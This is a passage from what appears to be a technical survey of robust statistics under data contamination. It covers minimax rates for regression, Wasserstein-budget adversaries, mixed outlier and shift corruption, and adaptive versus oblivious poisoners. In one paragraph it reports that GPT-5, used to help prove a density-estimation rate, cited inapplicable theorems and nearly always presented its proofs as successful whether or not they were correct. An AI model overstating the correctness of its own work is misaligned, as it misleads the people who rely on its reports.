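For a single input and curves with a limited ∫(f″)², the root-mean-square error keeps the rate it has without poisoning, n^(−2/5), for up to about n^0.4 changed outputs. With a million records, the error is 0.004 for up to about 250 changed outputs. With more changes, the analyst has to increase λ, and the guarantee becomes (q/n)^(2/3), where q/n is the fraction of outputs changed. This is 0.046 when 1% are changed. The error still goes to zero as the sample grows if q/n does too. If q/n stays constant, no estimator can guarantee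 an error that goes to zero.

The result assumes that the false outputs stay within a known range. A spline is a weighted average of the outputs, so a single false output could shift it without limit if its size were unrestricted. Moradi and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that extreme values are easy to detect and remove.

Their lower bound on the contamination term for root-mean-square error, (q/n)^(3/2), is only 0.001 at 1% contamination, far below the spline's 0.046. The hidden-bump argument gives a stronger bound. If ∫(f″)² is limited, a bump of width w can be about w^(3/2) high. With normal noise, the adversary can hide the bump if its height times its width is at most of order q/n. The tallest hidden bump has a height of (q/n)^(3/5), or 0.063, and a root-mean-square size of (q/n)^(4/5), or 0.025. The spline's guarantee for the largest error is also of order (q/n)^(3/5),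 so no estimator can improve on its order under heavy contamination. For root-mean-square error at 1% contamination, the spline's 0.046 is about twice the hidden-bump bound, ignoring constants.

### Local metric entropy and star-shaped classes

These regression results each concern a particular kind of smoothness. *Minimaxity in Robust Nonparametric Regression* (Li and Neykov, 2026) proves bounds for any star-shaped class of regression functions, extending the approach that Liu and Neykov took to densities. It assumes strong contamination, in which the adversary can replace inputs as well as outputs.

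The clean rate depends on how many distinguishable functions the class contains near any one function. Fix a distance η, measured as a root-mean-square difference over the inputs. Take a function in the class and all other members within η of it, and count how many of these can be selected so that every two are at least η/c apart, where c is a large constant. The *local metric entropy* at η is the logarithm of the largest such count, over all choices of the function in the middle. The *critical radius* η\* is the largest η for which

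nη² ≤ local metric entropy at η.

The left side is the order of the information, measured by KL divergence, that n records provide about functions η apart. The right side is the information needed to identify one function among those in the neighbourhood. At distances well above η\*, the records are enough to tell the functions apart. For a linear rule with d coefficients, the count grows exponentially in d, so the entropy is of order d at every scale. Solving nη² = d gives the parametric rate √(d/n).

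With contamination, the root-mean-square error depends on the tails of the noise:

- If the noise has a bounded variance at every input, the error is of order max(η\*, √ε).
- If the noise is sub-Gaussian and the differences between functions in the class are too, the error is at least of order max(η\*, ε) and at most of order max(η\*, ε log(e/ε)).

An estimator can also always keep its error within the diameter of the class. Ignoring constants, the contamination term at ε = 0.01 is 0.1 for noise with bounded variance and between 0.01 and 0.056 for sub-Gaussian noise.

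The estimator searches the class in stages. It starts with a spread-out list of functions, selects one through pairwise comparisons, then repeats the process with a finer list near the selected function. To compare two functions, it computes the difference between their squared residuals on each record and takes a trimmed mean of these differences. It uses half of the records to set upper and lower cutoffs, then averages the differences from the other half after moving any value outside the cutoffs to the nearest one.

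The trimmed mean determines the power of ε. When the differences have only a bounded variance, false records can shift their mean by order √ε, as in the resilience calculation for means. In the sub-Gaussian case, each difference contains the product of the noise and the gap between the two functions, and the tail of this product can fall like e^(−t) instead of e^(−t²/2). The most extreme fraction ε of a distribution with this tail averages log(e/ε), so the upper bound contains ε log(e/ε). Li and Neykov leave open whether the logarithm is necessary.

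The limit on the noise variance must hold at every input, not just on average. In Li and Neykov's example, the noise is concentrated where two candidate functions differ. The error is then of order n^(−1/4), or 0.03 for a million records, even without contamination, although η\* is at most of order √(log n/n), or 0.004.

Normal noise alone is not enough to avoid an error of order √ε. In another of the paper's examples, the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the class contains functions that equal a constant up to some threshold and 0 above it. Suppose ε = 0.01. One candidate equals 1 for inputs below 0.005 and 0 elsewhere, and the other is 0 everywhere. Of 10,000 records, only about 50 have inputs below 0.005, and the adversary can replace all of them. The two candidates then produce the same data, but their root-mean-square distance is √0.005, or about 0.07. The sub-Gaussian theorem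 excludes this class because two of its functions can differ greatly on a tiny share of the inputs.

This estimator is too slow for most problems. It also needs an upper bound on ε and a good approximation of the distances between functions, which depend on the distribution of the clean inputs.

### Smooth curves and sparse linear rules

For functions of smoothness β with d inputs, the same kind of cell count as for smooth densities gives a local metric entropy of order η^(−d/β). Solving nη² = η^(−d/β) gives η\* = n^(−β/(2β+d)), the usual clean rate. With noise of bounded variance, the error is therefore of order

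max{ n^(−β/(2β+d)), √ε }.

For a million records, one input variable and β = 1, the error rate without poisoning is 0.01. The rate stays at that level until about 100 records are replaced, and rises to 0.1 when 10,000 are replaced.

The sub-Gaussian theorem does not apply to this class, because a narrow bump can be very tall compared with its root-mean-square size. Li and Neykov's approach gives only √ε here, even for normal noise, which they describe as a limitation. For β = 1 and one input, however, no method can reach order ε under strong contamination, because the hidden-bump argument works with normal noise and gives a lower bound of order ε^(3/4) on the error. Zhao and Wan's corrected estimator attains ε^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, when the adversary changes only outputs.

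In *sparse linear regression*, there are p inputs but at most s of them affect the output. The class is star-shaped but not convex, since the average of two sparse rules may use up to 2s inputs. To identify a rule, the learner has to find which s inputs matter and estimate their coefficients. The entropy is of order s log(ep/s), which gives

η\* = √(s log(ep/s)/n).

With p = 10,000, s = 20 and a million records, η\* is 0.012. If the inputs are independent and normal, the difference between two linear rules is also normal, so both theorems apply. Ignoring constants, the clean rate still holds with up to about 140 replaced records when the noise has only a bounded variance. When the noise is sub-Gaussian, that limit rises to somewhere between 1,600 and 12,000. Li and Neykov note that Chao Gao had already obtained a contamination term of order ε for normal noise under Huber contamination.

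The next table lists contamination terms for parametric and nonparametric targets, omitting constants and most logarithmic factors. The curve in the table has one input and a bounded slope.

| Target | Clean data and attack | Loss | Contamination term | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Normal data | Distance | ε | 0.01 |
| Mean | Bounded variance | Distance | √ε | 0.1 |
| Sparse linear rule | Sub-Gaussian noise, strong contamination | Root-mean-square | ε to ε log(e/ε) | 0.01 to 0.056 |
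| Sparse linear rule | Bounded noise variance, strong contamination | Root-mean-square | √ε | 0.1 |
| Curve | Normal noise, false outputs at random inputs | Root-mean-square | ε | 0.01 |
| Curve | Light-tailed noise, adversary chooses the outputs | Root-mean-square | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 |
| Curve | Light-tailed noise, adversary chooses the outputs | Largest error | √ε | 0.1 |
| Curve | Bounded noise variance, strong contamination | Root-mean-square | √ε | 0.1 |

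The entries for the parametric targets and the curve both range from 0.01 to 0.1. Heavier tails raise the contamination term from ε to √ε for both a mean and a sparse linear rule. For the curve, measuring the largest error instead of the root-mean-square error raises the term from ε^(3/4) to √ε, with the same data and attack. The number of parameters affects the clean rate much more than the contamination term. With a million records, the clean rate is about 0.002 for a linear rule with three coefficients and 0.01 for the curve. But if 1% of the records are false and the noise has only a bounded variance, the error is about 0.1 for both.

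## 2019 to 2025: when every data point moves a little

A badly calibrated instrument shifts every reading slightly, so all the readings are wrong even though none is an outlier. A limit on the fraction of false records cannot describe this damage, but Wasserstein distance can, because it measures how far records move. Here ρ denotes the largest average movement the adversary may cause, in the units of the data, and ε remains a fraction of the records.

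A W₁ budget of ρ lets the adversary move every record by ρ, or one record in a thousand by 1,000ρ. The mean moves by at most ρ in both cases, because it cannot move farther than the records do on average. Zhu and colleagues, in a paper that first appeared in 2019, therefore call mean estimation trivial under this budget. With unlimited data, the sample mean is within ρ of the true mean. No estimator can guarantee a smaller error, because the adversary can take two copies of a distribution whose means are 2ρ apart and shift each by ρ so that they coincide.

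The analyst doesn't need to assume anything about the tails of the clean data. In the earlier data set of 99% zeros and 1% millions, if the W₁ budget is 0.1, the true average is within 0.1 of 10,000.

### Second moments and regression

The second moment, the average of the squared values, is much easier to distort. Moving one record in 10,000 from 0 to 1,000 uses a W₁ budget of only 0.1 but adds 100 to the second moment. Moving fewer records farther on the same budget can increase it without limit, so the learner has to assume something about the tails of the clean data.

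Zhu and colleagues assume that the k-th moment is at most 1 in every direction, for some k above 2. They prove that the best achievable error for the second moment is then of order

ρ^(1−1/(k−1)).

A simple attack explains the exponent. Suppose a fraction a of the clean records lies at distance t from zero and the rest lie at zero. Moving the distant records to zero uses a·t of the adversary's budget ρ and removes a·t² from the second moment. If the adversary uses the whole budget, a·t = ρ and the second moment falls by ρt. The moment condition a·t^k ≤ 1 limits t to ρ^(−1/(k−1)), which gives the rate above. At ρ = 0.01, the adversary can hide a second moment of 0.1 if k = 3 and 0.046 if k = 4. If the analyst knows only that the second moment is at most 1, the adversary can hide all of it at any ρ by moving a fraction ρ² of the records from 1/ρ to zero.

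The upper bound adapts the resilience argument for outliers, in which deleting a few records from either of two close distributions produces the same midpoint. With a W₁ budget, the argument moves records inwards instead of deleting them. It starts with two clean distributions, P0 and P1, within W₁ distance 2ρ of each other, and uses their squared values in one direction.

1. Take the cheapest way of moving the records of P0 so that they follow P1.
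2. Choose a level m and stop each record at the point on its path where its squared value is closest to m.
3. Adjust m until it equals the average squared value of the stopped records. Call their distribution R.
4. Starting from either P0 or P1, the records can reach R with an average movement of at most 2ρ, and their squared values move only towards m.

Inward moves cannot create extreme values, so bounding the tails of the clean distribution also bounds how much these moves can change the second moment. The second moments of P0 and P1 are both close to that of R, and therefore to each other. This bounds the modulus of continuity, which in turn bounds the error of the minimum distance estimator.

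In d dimensions, the W₁ distance between a sample of n records and its source shrinks only as n^(−1/d), which is 0.25 for a million records in ten dimensions. Zhu and colleagues replace W₁ with a weaker distance that compares distributions along one direction at a time, using only the averages of linear functions and of functions that are flat up to a threshold and then rise linearly. If the fourth moments are bounded, this distance between the sample and its source is of order √(d/n) + n^(−3/8), or about 0.009 in the same example.

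Linear regression also needs a limit on the coefficients if the adversary can move the inputs. Suppose the inputs are standard normal and the output is exactly 1,000 times the input. Shrinking every input by 1% moves the records by 0.008 on average. The result looks exactly like clean data with a coefficient of 1,010, and predictions made with the two coefficients typically differ by 10. With larger coefficients, the same small movement could cause an error of any size.

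If the coefficients are bounded and the inputs and noise have bounded k-th moments, Zhu and colleagues bound how far the mean squared prediction error can exceed the assumed maximum noise variance. When the noise variance equals that maximum, the root-mean-square difference between the learner's predictions and those of the best linear rule is of order ρ^(1/4) for k = 3 and ρ^(1/3) for k = 4. Ignoring constants, these are 0.1 and 0.046 at ρ = 0.0001.

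### Constant, independent and joint shifts

Chao and Dobriban limit the root-mean-square movement instead of the average movement. The corresponding distance is called Wasserstein-2, or W₂, and it penalizes long moves more heavily. Moving one record in 10,000 by 1,000 has a W₁ cost of 0.1 but a W₂ cost of 10. They study three kinds of adversary:

- Under a *constant shift*, every record moves by the same amount in the same direction, up to a distance of ρ.
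- Under an *independent shift*, the records come independently from a single distribution within W₂ distance ρ of the clean one.
- Under a *joint shift*, each record's distribution must be within ρ of the clean one, but the adversary can coordinate the movements across the sample.

For squared loss, they calculate the exact minimax risk for estimating a mean when the average variance per coordinate is at most σ². The sample mean achieves this risk under all three kinds of shift and at every ρ. The table gives the square roots of these risks, with a worked example for one dimension, 100 records, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.1.

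| Shift | Smallest worst-case root-mean-square error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | σ√(d/n) | 0.100 |
| Constant | √(ρ² + dσ²/n) | 0.141 |
| Independent | √(ρ² + dσ²/(n − 1)) | 0.142 |
| Joint | ρ + σ√(d/n) | 0.200 |

The formula for independent shifts applies when ρ is above σ√d/(n − 1), about 0.01 in the example. For smaller ρ, the error is (ρ + σ√d)/√n, and the adversary does most harm by stretching the data away from the true mean, which makes the sample mean noisier. For larger ρ, the adversary mainly shifts all the data in one direction.

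A joint adversary can do more damage because it sees the sample mean's chance error. In the example, it doubles this error by adding it to every record. The error is typically 0.1, so the attack fits the budget. When the clean data are normal, the learner cannot undo the attack, because the gaps between records are unchanged and contain no information about the centre. The shifted sample mean is the only evidence of where the centre lies.

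These results reverse the ranking that holds under outliers, where the median is optimal for normal data and the sample mean has no error bound. Under a W₂ budget of 0.1, the mean moves by at most 0.1, but an adversary can move the median of standard normal data from 0 to 0.42 by raising the 16% of records between those values to 0.42.

For linear regression, Chao and Dobriban hold the inputs fixed and let the adversary move the outputs by a root-mean-square distance of ρ. Ordinary least squares attains the smallest possible worst-case prediction error, which is again exactly ρ + σ√(d/n), where d is now the number of coefficients and σ is the size of the noise. With 10 coefficients, 1,000 records, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.05, the error is 0.15. The worst attack pushes the outputs in the direction of the error that least squares already makes. The coefficients need no bound because the inputs do not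 move. For estimating the coefficients themselves, the error of least squares is within a factor of two of the best possible.

### When the modulus is too small

The sample mean is a poor choice for some clean distributions. Suppose the data are uniform on an interval of length 1 with an unknown centre. The best estimator for clean data is the midrange, the average of the smallest and largest records. With 10,000 records, its root-mean-square error is about 0.00007, compared with 0.0029 for the sample mean. The midrange is accurate because the distribution has sharp edges and the extreme records lie very close to them.

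An adversary can blur the edges. To spread each edge over a width τ, it has to move a fraction of about τ of the records by a distance of about τ. The mean squared movement is then of order τ³, so a W₂ budget of ρ allows a blur of width ρ^(2/3). Chao and Dobriban calculate that each blurred record carries an amount of information about the centre of order 1/τ, which leaves an error of order √(τ/n). With their constant, the error under independent shifts is at least

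0.78 × ρ^(1/3)/√n.

At ρ = 0.0001 and 10,000 records, this is 0.00036. The modulus of continuity gives a bound of only ρ, or 0.0001, because the adversary can make two of these uniform distributions identical if their centres are at most 2ρ apart. The larger of the clean rate and the modulus bound is therefore less than a third of the error that blurring causes.

The modulus bound is too small because it counts only attacks that make two distributions identical. Blurring leaves the distributions different, but a learner needs many more records to tell them apart. For a sample of 10,000, blurring matters most when the budget ρ is roughly between 0.000001 and 0.001. With a smaller budget, the ordinary sampling error of the midrange is larger than the error from blurring, and with a larger budget, a plain shift does more harm.

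The best estimator in this range is still unknown. In the example, the guarantee for the sample mean is 0.003, about eight times the lower bound. The guarantee for the midrange is worse, at 0.01, because the adversary can use all its allowed movement on the few records near the edges. Chao and Dobriban conjecture that it would be better to average a less extreme pair, such as roughly the 460th smallest and 460th largest records here. They estimate that this would give an error of order ρ^(2/3), or 0.002.

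### How the density rate was settled

In 2023, Chao and Dobriban also studied the density at a single point x₀ under independent W₂ shifts, with one measurement per record. They required the observed density, like the true one, to be smooth, which prevents the adversary from piling up records at one point. For a density of smoothness β, they proved that the contamination term lies between order ρ^(2β/(2β+1)) and order ρ^(β/(β+2)). At β = 1 and ρ = 0.001, these orders are 0.01 and 0.1. They suspected that the true order matches the upper bound.

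Neither was. Dobriban (2025), in *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance*, describes how he found the exact rate with the help of GPT-5 Pro, a language model from OpenAI. For d measurements per record and a budget of ρ in W_r, the distance that averages the r-th power of the movement, the error is of order

max{ n^(−β/(2β+d)), ρ^(β/(β+1+d/r)) }.

In the example, with d = 1 and r = 2, the contamination term is ρ^(2/5), or 0.063. A higher r penalizes long moves more heavily, which reduces the error. At the same ρ, the term is 0.1 for r = 1 and approaches 0.032 as r grows.

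Both halves of the proof improve on an earlier estimate. For the upper bound, the learner uses a kernel estimator, which is a weighted share of the records in a window of width w around x₀. The weight falls gradually to zero towards the edge of the window. Contamination biases the estimate by moving records to places where they have a different weight. The 2023 proof multiplied the typical movement by the steepest slope of the weight function, which is of order 1/w², and obtained a bias of ρ/w². This treats every record as if it were in the window. The new argument follows the records along their paths:

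1. Match clean records to observed ones in the cheapest way, and move each record in a straight line from its clean position to its observed one.
2. The change in a record's weight is the slope of the weight function times the distance moved, added up along the line. Wherever the line lies outside the window, the slope is zero.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average change is at most the root-mean-square slope times the root-mean-square movement. At any moment, only a fraction of order w of the records is in the window, so the root-mean-square slope is of order √w × 1/w² = w^(−3/2).

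The bias is therefore at most of order ρ/w^(3/2), or ρ/w^(1+d/r) in general. The density also varies by about w^β within the window. At β = 1 and ρ = 0.001, both errors are 0.063 when w = 0.063. The old formula gives a bias of 0.25 at the same width.

The lower bound again comes from hiding a bump of height h and width about w = h^(1/β). Under a W₂ budget, the adversary hides it best by moving every record near the bump a little instead of moving a few records all the way across it. These records make up a fraction of about w of the data and each moves by about hw, so the root-mean-square movement over all records is about hw^(3/2). In the example, the tallest bump that ρ = 0.001 can hide is 0.063 high, and hiding it requires moving about 6% of the records by about 0.004 each. The resulting lower bound matches the upper bound.

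The 2023 proof used a general inequality that bounds the Wasserstein distance W₂ by the square root of a KL divergence. That bound is of order h√w and does not account for how short the movements are, so it overstates the W₂ distance needed to hide a bump. GPT-5 suggested using the Benamou–Brenier formula instead, which treats the moving records as a flowing fluid. Any flow that turns one density into the other gives an upper bound on W₂, and a simple flow around the bump gives a bound of the right order.

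The learner only needs to widen the estimator's window. With a million records and β = 1, a W₂ budget of ρ = 0.001 could cause a bias of order 1 at the clean-data width of 0.01. Widening the window to 0.063 reduces the bias to 0.063. The clean rate of 0.01 still holds if ρ is at most about 0.00001. Dobriban contrasts this with Huber contamination, under which plain averages usually fail. The contrast is weaker for estimating the density at a point, because a plain average over a wide enough window also attains the Huber rate.

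The work took a few weeks and hundreds of queries, and Dobriban estimates that it might otherwise have taken several months. He pasted drafts of the theorem and proof into GPT-5, asked for better bounds and checked the answers himself. The model supplied the path argument and the fluid formula, which he had not known. It also cited theorems that covered only Euclidean distance, and its answers nearly always presented a proof as successful, whether or not it was correct. The path argument works only if the density of records stays bounded halfway along their paths, and proving this was the hardest step. The model could not find a proof until Dobriban gave it a sketch, which it completed.

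### Outliers and small movements together

Real data can contain both outliers and small errors in every record. The ordinary Wasserstein distance describes this mixture poorly because a few outliers can dominate it. In *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance*, Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld (2024) study a partial version that leaves out the fraction ε of the probability mass that adds most to the distance. Suppose all records start at 0, and an adversary moves 5% of them to 100 and the rest to 0.1. The W₁ distance is about 5.1, but the partial distance with ε = 0.05 is only about 0.1.

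A combined budget allows any attack whose partial distance is at most ρ. The best achievable error for the mean is of order ρ plus the error term for outliers alone. No lower order is possible, because the adversary can use either budget on its own. *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (Pittas and Pensia, 2024) proves that efficient algorithms attain this sum, apart from sampling error. As before, the outlier term is √ε with bounded variance. If the covariance is known, it is ε^(1−1/k) with bounded k-th moments and ε√(log(1/ε)) with sub-Gaussian tails. At ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.02, ignoring constants, the error is 0.12 with bounded variance and 0.041 with sub-Gaussian data.

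It was not obvious that an efficient algorithm could do this, because the filter for outliers looks for directions with unusually high variance, and small average movements can raise the variance without limit, as the second-moment attack shows. In one dimension, the problem has a simple solution. At most a fraction ε of the records can move farther than ρ/ε, and the filter can treat these as extra outliers. The movements of the remaining records have a mean square of at most ρ × ρ/ε = ρ²/ε, and variance of that order can hide a shift in the mean of only about ρ. Pittas and Pensia prove a version of this for many dimensions, so existing filters work with no change except a higher threshold.

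Their adversary is also stronger than the one in earlier work, because they limit the average movement in each direction separately. Suppose the adversary adds independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each of 100 measurements. A record then moves by about 1 in total, but only about 0.08 on average in any one direction. A guarantee based on total movement would allow an error of order 1, while theirs allows an error of order 0.08, plus the terms for outliers and sampling.

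The two terms also add when the goal is to learn a whole distribution. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024), in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, measure the W₁ error of the estimated distribution after projecting it onto any k dimensions. For clean data with bounded variance, their efficient algorithm has an error of order

√(kε) + ρ,

plus a sampling term that shrinks like n^(−1/2) for k up to 2 and like n^(−1/k) for larger k. With k = 1 the problem is about as hard as estimating a mean, and with k = d it covers the whole distribution. At ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the two contamination terms add up to 0.2 for k = 1 and to 1.1 for k = 100.

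Only the outlier term grows with the dimension k. A fraction ε of the clean records can lie about √(k/ε) from the centre without making the variance large in any direction. If the adversary deletes them, the learner's error is about ε × √(k/ε) = √(kε). The error from small movements does not grow with k, because this budget limits their total length across all dimensions.

The earlier *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) applies the combined budget to decisions, such as choosing a prediction rule. The learner considers every distribution that has bounded variance and lies within the allowed partial distance of the observed data, then picks the decision with the smallest worst-case average loss. Let L be the steepest rate at which the best decision's loss changes as a record moves, and let d be the number of measurements per record. The learner's average loss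 on clean data exceeds that of the best decision by at most order L(ρ + √(dε)). With L = 1, d = 4, ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, this expression equals 0.25, of which outliers account for 0.2. A learner that allows only for small movements has no comparable guarantee, because in some simple regression problems a small fraction of outliers can make its excess loss arbitrarily large.

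## 2021 to 2026: attackers who see the sample, and unknown contamination levels

A distance between distributions models an *oblivious* attacker, who acts before the data is drawn. A real poisoner may be *adaptive*, reading the training set before deciding what to change. Strong contamination is the adaptive version of total variation contamination. In the adaptive version of Huber's model, the attacker reads the clean records and then adds false ones.

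### How an adaptive attacker imitates an oblivious one

An adaptive attacker can do almost everything an oblivious one can. Suppose an oblivious attacker replaces P with a distribution Q at total variation distance ε. An adaptive attacker can use the coupling of P and Q that changes the fewest records, a fraction ε on average. It draws each record's replacement from the coupling, conditional on the clean record. The learner then receives independent records from Q, as it would from the oblivious attacker.

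The only obstacle is that the number of records the oblivious attack changes varies by chance, while the adaptive attacker has a fixed cap. Hopkins and colleagues allow for this by doubling the cap, but a smaller margin is enough in a large sample. With 1,000 records, an oblivious attack at level 0.04 exceeds a cap of 5% of the records about 5% of the time. With 10,000 records, it does so less than once in 100,000 attempts. Vallinayagam and colleagues use this argument to show that the margin can be any fixed fraction of ε once the sample is a large enough multiple of 1/ε.

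*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022, first released in 2021) gives a simple example of how much more an adaptive attacker can do than an oblivious one. A learner tosses a fair coin 10,000 times and outputs 1 if the number of heads is a multiple of 100, which happens about 1% of the time. An oblivious attacker who changes the coin's bias slightly makes almost no difference, because the number of heads still varies by about 50 by chance. An adaptive attacker can count the heads, change at most 50 tosses and get an output of 1 every time.

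The learner can defend itself by collecting a million tosses and applying its rule to a random 10,000 of them. The attacker has to make its changes before the random selection, so it no longer controls the exact count.

Statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, do not need this defence. Blanc and colleagues prove that any such algorithm that withstands an oblivious attacker also withstands the adaptive one. On a large sample, averages are close to their expected values, so an attacker who can shift them by changing records could have shifted them almost as far by changing the distribution. Blanc and colleagues also prove that random subsampling protects every algorithm against attackers who only add records. Subsampling would therefore fix a known weakness of the lasso, a regression method that keeps only a few inputs. Added records can make one lasso-based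 procedure select the wrong inputs, but only if the attacker has seen the data.

### A gap in mean testing

Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, found a problem in which seeing the data does help the attacker. The learner must decide whether normal records in d dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction, have a mean of zero or a mean at least α away from zero. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of records it needs is of order

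- √d/α² on clean data;
- max{ √d/α², dε³/α⁴, min(d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/α^(8/3), dε/α²) } against an oblivious attacker;
- max{ √d/α², dε²/α⁴ } against an adaptive attacker.

With a million dimensions, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, these expressions equal 100,000, about 220,000 and 1,000,000.

The adaptive attacker has an advantage because it can see the direction in which the clean records' sum happens to point. Suppose there are a million records in a million dimensions, and the true mean is zero. Their sum is a vector of length about a million, pointing in a random direction. The attacker adds 10,000 false records, each half a standard deviation out in that direction. Each one looks ordinary, but together they increase the squared length of the sum by about 10¹⁰, as much as a true mean of length 0.1 would. An oblivious attacker has to choose a direction before seeing the records, and that direction will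 almost certainly be nearly perpendicular to the sum.

Canonne and colleagues suggest that keeping training data secret may therefore be a partial defence against poisoning. Secrecy helps only with some tasks and methods. *Estimating* the mean to within α takes on the order of d/α² records against either attacker, or 100 million in the example. The gap in mean testing also seems to disappear for efficient algorithms. They give an efficient test that attains the adaptive rate, and evidence that no efficient test can do much better, even under Huber contamination.

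### A general equivalence and its price

Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, a paper first released in 2024, proved that subsampling works for every algorithm and every standard type of corruption. Take an algorithm that uses n records and succeeds against an oblivious attacker. Collect m records, let the adaptive attacker corrupt them, and run the algorithm on a random n of the m. The success probabilities against the two attackers then differ by at most τ if m is of order

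n⁴(log k)²/τ⁴.

Here k is the number of values the attacker can give any one record, and it must be finite. If the attacker can only delete records, k is 2, because each record is either kept or deleted. If the attacker can replace records with anything, k is the number of possible records. Continuous measurements must be rounded first, and log k is then proportional to the number of bits in a record.

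The increase in sample size is polynomial but very large. For n = 100, τ = 0.1 and an attacker who only deletes, the expression is about 500 billion, ignoring constants. The true increase may be much smaller, but Blanc and Valiant show that some polynomial increase is unavoidable, using the task of estimating how many different values a uniform distribution can produce. If there are a million values, a sample of 10,000 records contains about 50 matching pairs, and the number of values can be estimated from that count. An adaptive attacker can delete one record from each pair, using only 0.5% of the sample, so that there seem to be far more values. An oblivious attacker cannot tell which values will be repeated. For N possible values, the task takes about √N records against the oblivious attacker and about N against the adaptive one, up to logarithmic factors.

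The theorem is therefore compatible with the gap in mean testing, where the sample sizes also differ only by a polynomial factor. If k is infinite, the gap can be unlimited. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) construct a class of distributions on an infinite set of values. When false records come from an oblivious attacker, a learner for this class can keep its error at most proportional to the contamination level. When an adaptive attacker only adds records, no sample size or constant of proportionality is enough to guarantee such a bound. The attacker takes a sample from one distribution and adds the records that a deleting attacker would have removed from a sample of another, which makes the two samples look alike. Lechner and colleagues call the problem "somewhat contrived".

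Blanc and Valiant conclude that hiding a data set adds little robustness. Their theorem supports this if polynomial factors are ignored, but the factor of five in the mean-testing example may matter when a learner has a fixed number of records.

### Adding, deleting and replacing records

In May 2026, Vallinayagam and colleagues compared types of corruption in the problem of choosing between two known distributions. They studied Huber contamination, total variation contamination, and *subtractive contamination*, in which the attacker can only delete data. Under subtractive contamination at level ε, the observed density is at most 1 + ε times the clean density everywhere.

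They prove that the three types are equally powerful if ε may change by a constant factor. Up to constants in the number of records:

- total variation contamination at level ε is no harder to handle than Huber contamination at 2ε;
- total variation contamination at level ε is no harder than subtractive contamination slightly above 2ε;
- Huber contamination at level ε is no harder than subtractive contamination slightly above ε.

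In the other direction, total variation contamination is at least as hard as the other two at the same ε, and Huber contamination is at least as hard as subtractive contamination. No factor smaller than 2 works in general for comparing Huber and total variation contamination.

Seeing the sample helps the attacker little in this problem. For any fixed δ above zero, the adaptive version of each attack at level ε lies between the oblivious versions at (1 − δ)ε and (1 + δ)ε in strength. The proof for total variation uses Huber's clipped test, calibrated to (1 + δ)ε. Changing one record moves the test's total score by at most the gap between the two clipping thresholds on the log scale. The worst oblivious attack at level (1 + δ)ε moves the score by this gap for each record it changes, and in a large sample it nearly always changes more than εn records. An adaptive attacker limited to εn changes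 therefore cannot do more damage. Seeing the sample helps the attacker more in mean testing, because the learner does not know in which direction the mean might lie.

These equivalences do not hold for learning a whole distribution. Lechner and colleagues cite a 2023 result that any class learnable from clean data remains learnable when an oblivious attacker adds records, but not always when the attacker deletes them.

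### When a small change in ε matters

Although constant factors in ε make the types of contamination comparable, they can greatly change the number of records a test needs. Vallinayagam and colleagues show this with two distributions on three values. For a small number a:

| Value | Probability under P | Probability under Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 − 10a | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 + 8a | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2a | 0 |

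If clean data contain even one 3, they must come from P. The other two values help little in telling the distributions apart, because their probabilities differ only slightly between the two distributions. The squared Hellinger distance is about 2a, nearly all of it from the value 3, so a test needs on the order of 1/(2a) clean records.

A total variation attacker at level a can remove this evidence. If P is true, it changes half of the 3s to 1s, and if Q is true, it changes a fraction a of the data from 1 to 3. The value 3 then has probability a in both cases, so the test has to rely on values 1 and 2. These contribute only about 64a² to the squared Hellinger distance. If the attacker's level is 0.9a, the probabilities of a 3 are 1.1a and 0.9a under P and Q respectively, so the value still helps somewhat to distinguish them. The table gives the order of the number of records needed, calculated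 as one over the squared Hellinger distance.

| Contamination level | a = 0.001 | a = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500,000 |
| 0.9a | 13,000 | 100 million |
| a | 16,000 | 16 billion |

At a = 0.000001, the last tenth of the budget multiplies the required sample by about 160. At a = 0.001, it increases the sample by only about a fifth, so the instability is severe only when contamination is very rare. Lowering the level from a to a − a^(1+t), for any t between 0 and 1/2, reduces the number of records from order 1/a² to order 1/a^(1+2t), a polynomial factor, even though the change in level is a vanishing share of a. Changes of order ε² or smaller have at most a constant effect, provided ε is at most a quarter of the total variation distance between the candidates.

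The same example shows why the factor of 2 is necessary. A Huber attacker cannot delete the 3s that P produces, so it needs a contamination level of about 2a to make them equally common under Q. At level a = 0.000001, the test needs about 6 million records under Huber contamination and 16 billion under total variation contamination.

A test that assumes too little contamination can choose the wrong distribution almost every time, given enough records. Suppose the true level is a = 0.000001 and the test assumes 0.9a. The test still counts each 3 as mild evidence for P. When Q is true, the attacker produces more 3s than the test allows for, and this surplus slightly outweighs the evidence for Q from the other values, so the average score favours P. At this a, the test fails if the assumed level is about 6% too low. At a = 0.001, it fails only if the assumed level is less than about half the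 true one.

An analyst who knows only an upper limit on ε should calibrate the test to that limit. This is safe but may require far more records than the true level does. The Scheffé test, which does not use ε, requires on the order of 1/TV² records when ε is at most a quarter of the distance TV between the candidates. In the example, TV is 10a, so the test requires on the order of 10,000 records at a = 0.001, compared with 500 for the best test on clean data.

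### Estimators that do not need ε

Estimators usually lose very little when ε is unknown. The median does not use ε, and Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, give a general method for estimators that do. It runs the estimator with a decreasing series of assumed levels. Suppose the estimator's error is at most the assumed level whenever that level is at least as high as the true one. One run might give these results:

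| Assumed level | Estimate | Range that must contain the truth if the level is high enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.21 |
| 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |
| 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.28 to 0.32 |

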